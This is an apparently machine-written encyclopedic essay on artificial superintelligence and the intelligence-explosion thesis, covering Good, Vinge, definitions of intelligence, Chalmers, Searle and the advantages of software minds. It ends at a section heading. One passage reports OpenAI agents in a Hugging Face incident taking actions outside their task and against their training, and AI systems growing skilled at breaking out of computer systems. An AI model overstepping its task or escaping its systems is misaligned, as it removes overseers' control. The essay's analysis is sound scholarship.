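# Artificial superintelligence as a software mind, and the argument that creating it leads to an intelligence explosion

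## The thesis and where it comes from

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all kinds of intellectual work. According to a long-standing thesis, people will write a computer program more intelligent than any human. Designing AI is intellectual work, so the program will design a better program than its makers could, and that successor will design a better one still. Each generation will arrive sooner than the last, until machines are far more intelligent than humans. Writers call this acceleration an intelligence explosion, and many call the event or period in which it happens the technological singularity.

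### Synthetic minds and enhanced humans

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), the overview that opens a volume of essays for and against the singularity, distinguishes two quite different scenarios that share that name.

In one scenario, progress in computing produces artificial agents, which the overview describes as "software-based synthetic minds". An agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions to bring about an outcome. A software mind is a mind that exists as a running program, so someone can copy it, pause it, edit it or move it to another computer. These minds then enter what Eden and colleagues call a "runaway reaction" of self-improvement. This is the version stated above.

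The other scenario comes from transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They expect drugs, genetic engineering and other enhancements to amplify human thinking until a posthuman race emerges, free of ageing and disease. David Pearce, a contributor to the volume, imagines humans rewriting their own genetic code in a "biointelligence explosion". The superintelligent beings in this scenario are people's descendants, or people themselves after many alterations, and Pearce thinks they will keep a biological core.

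Uploads fit neither description neatly. An upload, or whole-brain emulation, would be a program that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does. A review of the essay collection *Intelligence Unbound* describes uploads as AIs based directly on individual human minds. An upload would have whatever advantages come with being software, but it would also start with a person's memories and values, which a program built from scratch need not have. Eden and colleagues classify uploads by origin and put them in the posthuman part of their volume. Someone interested in how fast a mind could copy or edit itself would have good reason to group them with AIs instead.

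### From Turing to Vinge

The fear that machines will overtake their makers is older than the computer. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined a people who had rejected advanced technology because they expected machines to evolve into something superior to themselves. Alan Turing had the novel in mind when he gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that at some stage people would have "to expect the machines to take control", because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He did not yet have the idea of a machine that designs the next machine.

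I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out a version of this argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that reaching a baby's intelligence from there would be a matter of money, and that a baby Newton's would take only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected an "explosive" development in science, by which he meant one far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. He guessed that it would come in 1978. In case machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, his fallback was specially bred men and women of exceptional genius. The essay therefore already contains both of the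 scenarios that Eden and colleagues later separated.

The most quoted version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century.

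Both of Good's dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which is a reason to distrust his predictions about timing, and perhaps those of later forecasters too. The missed dates are not evidence against his claim that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, because nobody has yet had one to test it with.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the thesis its present name and much of its pessimism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast is still open. He took the word "singularity" from the mathematician John von Neumann,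 who, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, had spoken of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.

Vinge used an analogy to argue that the change would be fast. Animals adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind running such simulations at much higher speed would differ from humans roughly as humans differ from other animals. It could also work on creating still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. The analogy makes a large change in speed easier to imagine, but it doesn't measure how hard the next mind would be to build, which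 is the subject of much of the later dispute.

Vinge named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network that, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that the people who use them count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

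Only the awakened computer is clearly an artificial agent of the kind in Good's 1965 paper. The other three routes involve human beings, and Vinge discussed them in a long section on what he called Intelligence Amplification. He thought this route was very likely much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. His suggestions included allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments. Eden and colleagues reasonably cite him as a source for the artificial-agent scenario, but his idea of the singularity was broader than theirs.

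### Three meanings of "singularity"

By the 2000s the meaning of "singularity" had shifted so much that people arguing about it often had different claims in mind. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted the discussion into three schools. A reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, associates accelerating change with Ray Kurzweil, the event horizon with Vinge, and the intelligence explosion with Good.

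Accelerating change is the claim that, over the long run, technology helps to produce more technology, so change is faster today than it was five centuries ago, and people who expect the future to resemble their own past will be surprised. Eden and colleagues recount that the American historian Henry Adams measured progress in 1904 by the amount of coal that society burned, derived a law of acceleration, and later calculated that the climax would come in about 2025. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extrapolates from computing and puts it around 2045. Critics doubt that these trends will continue. Theodore Modis, for example, maintains that technological progress always levels off after a period that looks like acceleration.

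The event-horizon claim is that humans cannot forecast what a superintelligent mind will do, because they cannot follow its reasoning. The name comes from the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded", and he reported that writers of careful science fiction had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. The claim could be true even if such a mind took a century to arrive.

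Good claimed that machines designing better machines would cause runaway self-improvement. This process would not depend on a centuries-long trend and could in principle begin during a period of otherwise slow progress.

Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. Falling chip prices support accelerating change, but they bear on self-improvement only if AI systems helped lower them. The strong form of accelerating change is also in tension with the event horizon, since a smooth curve makes forecasting possible. Public figures still mix the meanings. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but also described the transition as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

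Mathematicians used the word "singularity" before any of these schools did, and in mathematics it can mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that people now commonly use "the Singularity" for any rapid take-off of AI, even if no quantity becomes infinite.

### How much acceleration makes an explosion

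Papers published in 2026 set very different thresholds for an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, uses it for the case where "AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time".

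*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lies between these and examines whether the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself. The paper counts AI progress as a software-driven intelligence explosion if it keeps accelerating with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues define nearly the same condition, but they call it self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from an explosion. The same events can therefore count as an explosion in one paper but not in the other.

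A hypothetical case shows how these definitions differ. Suppose that AI systems take over AI research, and that progress runs at ten times today's pace for two years and then falls back. Chan and colleagues would call this an explosion, because a year of advances at the old pace would take about five weeks. Cunningham and colleagues would not, because nothing went to infinity. For *Efficiency vs Capability*, the answer would depend on whether the developer had needed more chips or more staff to get there. The choice of definition would hardly matter to people living through those two years, but it matters a good deal when someone reports that an explosion is likely or unlikely.

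Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes capabilities will become infinite. Researchers who use equations in which they do typically expect the equations to stop matching reality before then, because of some physical or practical limit. They claim only that the equations might fit a substantial part of the growth in capabilities.

Some definitions don't specify speed. The blog post *The Singularity* (2012) states an "Explosion Thesis" in which every AI creates a more intelligent AI, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. This process could take a few days or a thousand years. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* sorts explosions by what the AI systems have to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or both of these plus chip production. Improving software involves the shortest delays, because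 building new factories takes far longer than training new models.

These usages mostly share the idea of a large acceleration of AI progress that AI systems cause by improving AI. The process behind it is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Ord uses that term even where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement in that sense has already begun, but this doesn't establish whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

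### What a present-day AI system is

Good imagined a machine that an engineer could teach about its own construction. Present systems differ from that machine in ways that affect what "designing a successor" would involve.

The core of an AI system is a model, a very large mathematical function with billions or more of adjustable numbers. Developers start with random values for these numbers and train the model, typically by having it predict the next fragment of text across enormous amounts of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training, using examples of good answers and practice. In mathematics and programming, models now generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed, as Chan and colleagues describe. According to heise online's *AI Safety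 Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training. A large training run can take three months or more.

Running the finished model is called inference. During inference, the numbers normally stay fixed, and the model turns an input into an output one fragment at a time. It often does better if it first writes out long reasoning, which takes more computation per answer.

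A model that only answers questions does not act outside the conversation. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and feeds back the result, and the model proposes the next one. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. An agent whose task is to write and test the code for training a new model is doing AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems.

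All of this uses computing power, or compute, which in practice means specialised chips and the time they run. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses that compete for the same machines. Training compute produces the model, experimental compute tests ideas for better models, and inference compute runs finished models, including those that work as researchers. Genewein and colleagues report that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year and that spending grows about 2.5 times a year, which together account for roughly fourfold annual growth in the largest training runs. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has much the same effect as having three times as many chips.

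Algorithms are important to the thesis because an AI system can work on them directly. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Today, a machine that designs its successor would be a set of agents that improve the data, code and training methods for the next model.

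Put this way, the thesis requires four things. Someone must build an agent that outdoes the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. Being software must give that agent advantages that human researchers lack. The agent must be able to use those advantages to improve itself or build a better successor. And the improvements must come faster and faster rather than become harder to find. People can accept the first condition and reject the last, and *The Singularity* lists that position separately on its scale of views. Cunningham and colleagues warn against assuming that fully automating AI research would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of work on self-improving AI, adds that even proven gains over a few generations need not continue.

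## What a superintelligent agent would be, and whether a program can be one

The thesis starts from an agent that does intellectual work better than the best humans, so "better" needs a definition. Most definitions compare the machine with people. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead proposed a formula that scores any agent, whether a human, a fly or a program.

### Definitions that compare the machine with people

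Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* depends on the word "all" in his definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities would be a superhuman designer of machines, which is the first step of the explosion. A critic can still doubt that anyone will build a machine that fits so strict a definition.

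The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened the definition slightly in *Superintelligence* (2014), to an intellect that performs far better than humans in virtually all the fields people care about. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, and machine design could be one. A system that was brilliant at medicine, law and physics but mediocre at AI research would count as a superintelligence for Bostrom, but Good's inference would not apply to it.

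The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three grades of artificial intelligence in his 2010 paper *The Singularity* (not the 2012 blog post of the same name). "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The comparison conveys a very large gap, but nobody knows how to measure the difference in intelligence between a mouse and the most intelligent human, or how to identify an equal difference above that human.

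Good and Chalmers compare the machine with individual people, but groups do most of the difficult intellectual work. A machine could far surpass any one physicist and still achieve less in a year than all the world's physicists together.

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Adding members or organising them better improves it, and it is best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, add that a quality superintelligence must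 think at least as fast as a human, which excludes a profound thinker who needs a century for each thought.

The forms differ in what they can do directly. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. It is much less clear what multiplying the quality of someone's thinking by ten would mean. Bostrom still holds that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. This is already a version of the intelligence explosion thesis, since it assumes that a fast but otherwise ordinary mind could, given enough time, design a qualitatively better one.

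None of this explains what intelligence is. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's book, calls his neglect of that question the biggest problem with his argument.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions from psychologists and other experts into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then expressed each part of that statement mathematically.

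In each cycle of their framework, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward represents the goal, much as a treat does when someone trains a dog. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

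The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

and its symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A computer must be able to calculate these probabilities, and the total reward must never exceed 1.
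- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the score. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Σ means that the products are added up over all such environments, and Υ is the resulting score.

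There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already reward this preference. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count most towards its score.

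Two environments from Legg and Hutter's paper are small enough to score by hand. In both, the agent has two buttons, and rewards halve with each cycle so that the total stays below 1. In the alternation game, the agent earns 2^(−k) in cycle k if its last two presses differed, and nothing otherwise. In the slide game, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide, where it can press button 1 to rest and earn 2^(−k−4), or button 2 to climb and earn nothing. At the top, pressing either button makes it slide down and earn 2^(−k).

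Two very simple agents are the Alternator, which presses 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, and the Climber, which always presses 2. The environment moves first, so in the alternation game the earliest possible reward comes in cycle 3. The Alternator earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 and so on, which adds up to 1/4. The Climber gets nothing because it never changes buttons. On the slide, the Climber goes up at once and earns 1/8 in cycle 3, 1/32 in cycle 5 and so on, for a total of 1/6. The Alternator rests on its first press, so all its slides come a cycle later and its total is about 0.099.

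Suppose the shortest program for the alternation game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the slide is 5 bits. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, and the Alternator's score is 0.25 × 1/8 + 0.099 × 1/32, or about 0.034. On another reference computer, the lengths might be 6 and 3 bits.

| Agent | Reward in the alternation game | Reward on the slide | Score with lengths 3 and 5 | Score with lengths 6 and 3 |
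|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator | 0.250 | 0.099 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| Climber | 0 | 0.167 | 0.005 | 0.021 |

The Alternator is more intelligent on the first computer and the Climber on the second, although neither has changed its behaviour. A full score would include infinitely many other environments but would still depend on the choice of computer.

Neither agent learns, but Legg and Hutter also compared agents that do, and found the formula's ranking of them sensible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. Its score rises if it can remember two steps back, which lets it discover the alternation game, and rises again if it can plan two steps ahead, which lets it discover that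 climbing the slide leads to a reward.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Even AIXI cannot score above 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so does the reward in each environment. Intelligence measured on this scale could therefore never go to infinity, even if some other measure of AI progress did.

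### Why nobody can compute the score, and what it leaves out

A researcher who finds a short program that describes an environment knows only that K is no larger than that program's length. To know K exactly, the researcher must rule out every shorter program. Many of these will run forever without giving an answer, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition rather than a test. They suggest that a practical test could use a sample of environments and a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time.

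The dependence on the reference computer is a more serious problem. Changing the computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected that number to be small for any reasonable choice. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a difference of 20 bits changes it about a millionfold.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how serious this problem can be. They picked an arbitrary policy and constructed weights that favour an environment in which any departure from that policy means zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment looks like a normal one, so the agent never gets evidence against it. An AIXI that starts with these weights will follow the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. By choosing the weights, Leike and Hutter could also bring the score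 of any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum and that of the ordinary AIXI arbitrarily close to the minimum. They concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had co-invented the measure. Their weights are contrived, and a good reason to prefer one reference computer would answer their objection, but they knew of no such reason.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. One reason to sympathize is that people care how an agent performs in this world, which is not a random selection of short programs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with much knowledge about Earth do better here than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

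The formula also leaves out speed and computing resources. It counts cycles rather than seconds, so a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than another but chooses the same actions gets the same score. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would therefore score no higher than an ordinary human. Legg and Hutter deliberately ignored computing resources, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. That is a reasonable choice for a definition of intelligence, and the formula shows that "more intelligent than any human" can have a precise meaning. But it is of little use for tracking an intelligence explosion, because whether progress in AI accelerates depends heavily on how long each improvement takes and how much compute it uses.

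### Whether intelligence is a single scale

All these definitions assume that agents can be ranked as more or less intelligent. There is some support for this in humans, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*, which some critics regard as a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real, Chalmers notes, abilities that go together in humans need not go together in machines. Some human intelligence tests include arithmetic and memory tasks, which are trivial for a computer. Legg and Hutter describe a program consisting only of routines for common IQ-test questions, which might get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless at anything else.

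François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that skill is only the output of intelligence. A developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from those it has met before. By this definition, if two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent. He also holds that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks and that general AI should be compared with humans, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favoured no species.

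To test this ability, Chollet built ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people but hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one type of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. It also argues that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially satisfy them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it.

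A system that is a poor learner by Chollet's standard could still become an excellent AI researcher by practising on a vast number of research problems, and it could use that skill to improve its successor. But research keeps producing problems that nobody has practised on. If each new generation of AI required unfamiliar ideas, an inefficient learner would need a great deal of new experience each time, and collecting it might take longer and longer.

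The usual reply to the single-scale objection is that the thesis doesn't need a single scale. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) agrees that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence. But he writes that an AI does not have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous: "it just needs to surpass enough of them". He adds that the more abilities it surpasses, the harder it is to tell how capable it is overall.

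Pachocki describes OpenAI's systems in September 2026 as having very uneven abilities. They can operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects, and they are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. They are less reliable at extending the values they were taught to new situations. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents respected the rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. Developers' choices also affect which abilities improve. He thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more focus, but it prioritizes automating AI research and work on alignment,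 which means getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI is therefore not trying to build the hypothetical superintelligence that is mediocre at AI research.

How many abilities are "enough" depends on the outcome. A system with superhuman hacking skills could do enormous harm without any ability in physics. Speeding up AI research takes a wider set of skills, including some that are hard to measure, such as judging which experiment is worth running. If a system lacked one of those skills, its strength in the others might be of limited use.

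Chalmers had given a more formal version of the reply that avoids the word "intelligence". It uses a capacity G, perhaps programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, perhaps some kind of reasoning. Systems with more G must be proportionately better at creating systems with still more G, people must be able to build a system with more G than they have, and large enough gains in G must bring gains in H. Under these conditions, G and H both explode unless something prevents systems from using their abilities.

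This version doesn't need a general scale, but its result depends on how abilities are related. Chalmers thinks an explosion would more plausibly extend to the capacity to do science than to the capacity to be happy. His argument also needs only one kind of system for which the relation holds. The objection that intelligence has many dimensions therefore doesn't refute the thesis, though it undermines the assumption that a system that rapidly improves at programming must rapidly improve at everything.

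### A mind that is grown

Good believed that people would have to understand more about human thought, or the brain, before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. Present AI systems did not come from such an understanding. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", because it results from repeating a simple optimisation step many times with enormous compute. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the finished system, much as neuroscientists find them in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole works. The people who order large training runs are sometimes surprised by the results.

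Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes frighten us", 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business and technology site, calls the phrase a way of shifting responsibility. People choose the data, the optimiser and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), and they decide when training starts and stops. The commentary adds that people may still be able to control a system that nobody can interpret.

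Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Developers choose the training process and are responsible for it, but nobody chooses the billions of numbers it produces, and nobody can tell from them what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation. This matters for the thesis because a system able to write excellent code would not automatically understand itself. The code that trains it is fairly short and readable, but most of what it has learned is in the numbers, which it may find as hard to interpret as its developers do.

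### Two arguments that human-level AI is possible

In 2010, when no AI system came close to general human ability, Chalmers gave two arguments that people could build one. The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers calls the brain a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ appear to do. An emulation need only be close enough to reproduce the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. If physical processes can be simulated to any desired accuracy, so can a brain. He concludes that there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries, unless there are what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to prevent it.

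Of the objections to the premises, Chalmers takes most seriously the view that the brain is not wholly mechanical, because a nonphysical mind changes what it does. If nobody could emulate or create such an influence, human-level AI might be impossible. He has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way that no machine could copy.

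His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This argument is weaker than it looks because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Human existence is poor evidence that it didn't, since anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded. Chalmers acknowledges this possibility and restates the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes clearer what an opponent must deny but does not settle how lucky the process was. The emulation argument avoids the problem because it relies on an existing brain rather than on repeating the process that produced it.

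Both arguments aim to show that human-level AI is possible, and neither gets as far as superintelligence. A more accurate emulation of a brain would not be cleverer than the original. Chalmers doubted that anyone would succeed by writing an AI's program directly, but thought a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce one, and present systems do come from learning. He also said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades (by 2040). In 2026, machines are already carrying out research projects, which is much better evidence than either argument that AI can match humans at intellectual work.

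### Searle's Chinese room

Some philosophers accept that a program could behave exactly like a person but deny that it would have a mind. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers to the questions. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program likewise handles symbols according to rules that refer only to their form. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

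The main reply is that the man is only one part of the system, corresponding to the computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. If anything does, it is the whole system of man, rules and written notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply respond that his head would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese although he does not. People's judgement of which side is more convincing largely depends on whether they already believe that organisation is enough to produce a mind.

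Chalmers holds that a system that reproduces a person's internal computational structure, and not just the person's answers, will also have the important inner aspects of that person's mind. If he is right, an emulation of a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese as the speaker did. We can conclude less from this about a trained language model, because nobody copied its internal structure from a brain.

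Legg and Hutter instead respond that understanding is irrelevant to a machine's power if it makes no difference to what the machine achieves. If it does make a difference, their formula partly measures it by measuring performance. They give the same answer to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. The machine's extreme inefficiency doesn't matter to them as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. Block's machine also can't serve as a model for an intelligence explosion, because if its table contained a design for a better AI, whoever filled in the table would already have had that design.

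Searle returned to the subject in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book for the *New York Review of Books*. He argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, and that people merely build them to behave as if they did. He dismissed the fear that superintelligent computers might set out to destroy humanity, on the grounds that a machine without motives cannot want to harm anyone.

This is a weaker argument than the Chinese room. Deep Blue chose moves that led to victory, and its opponents had to respond to them, even though it did not want to win in Searle's sense. A program that chooses its actions well can likewise design a successor or break into a network without real desires. What a superintelligent agent would aim at is a separate question, but the answer doesn't depend on whether its aims involve feelings.

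### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can do everything the human mind can do. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument. Both arguments rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

Suppose a program can prove everything a human mathematician can prove about whole numbers. Its proofs follow from a fixed set of axioms and rules, F. Gödel showed how to construct from F a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove G, so G is true. A human can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the program cannot prove it. The same argument applies to any program, so Lucas concluded that minds are not machines.

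The weak point is the claim that the human can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To know that G is true, the human also has to know that F is consistent. For a set of rules complicated enough to capture everything a mathematician can do, there is no reason to think that any human could know this. Hilary Putnam made essentially this objection in 1960. Real mathematicians also make mistakes, so an accurate model of one might not be consistent.

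Penrose thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regards it as a mechanical system. Chalmers also replies that, even if Penrose is right, people might build an artificial system that uses the same processes. He responds similarly to Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus's view leaves room for machines that work in some other way, for instance as networks of simple connected units, like today's AI models.

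Chalmers's reply to Penrose defends superintelligence in general better than it defends the idea of a software mind. A machine that depended on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce would be artificial and could still be superintelligent, but it would not be a program that can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. People might not be able to copy, pause or edit it as they can software.

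### Where consciousness would matter

Each step of the thesis concerns what a system can do, so Chalmers uses "intelligence" in his argument to mean only behaviour and dispositions to behave. Systems whose output looked superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Someone who accepts Searle's argument and considers the machine a mindless program can therefore still expect an intelligence explosion.

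Consciousness would matter to the thesis if some intellectual work required it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) examines theories of what consciousness does and notes that various theories imply specific cognitive abilities. If general intelligence required those abilities, developers would have to build them in or get them from training. That would be an obstacle in principle only if no program could have them, which brings back the view that a nonphysical mind affects behaviour in ways no machine can copy.

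Consciousness matters much more to the value of the outcome. A person who uploads their mind to a computer in the hope of surviving needs the resulting program to be conscious and to be them, however well it imitates their conversation. Likewise, if machines without experiences replaced humanity, a future full of scientific achievement might contain nobody who could enjoy it.

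## What a mind gains by being software

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveyed what a mind might gain from running on a computer, whether or not it was copied from a human brain. Two years later, Bostrom listed ten such advantages in *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala and Bostrom both wrote before any program could do research, so present systems allow a partial check of their expectations.

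### Running faster

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about two billion cycles in the same time. Bostrom pointed out this ten-million-fold gap, and also that the slowness of neurons limits the brain to at most about a hundred successive steps in anything it does in under a second.

One step of thought may take a great many operations, so the gap does not mean that a software mind would think ten million times faster. Language models generate text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations for each token.

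Even a small gain in speed can matter. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month every year. Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) holds that many problems in reasoning and decision making need more sequential computation, however much a system does in parallel. It argues that language models benefit from writing out their reasoning because this adds sequential steps.

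Waiting limits the advantage of thinking faster. A researcher that thought a thousand times faster than a human would wait 250 years of its own time for a three-month training run to finish.

### Copies, and the hardware to run them

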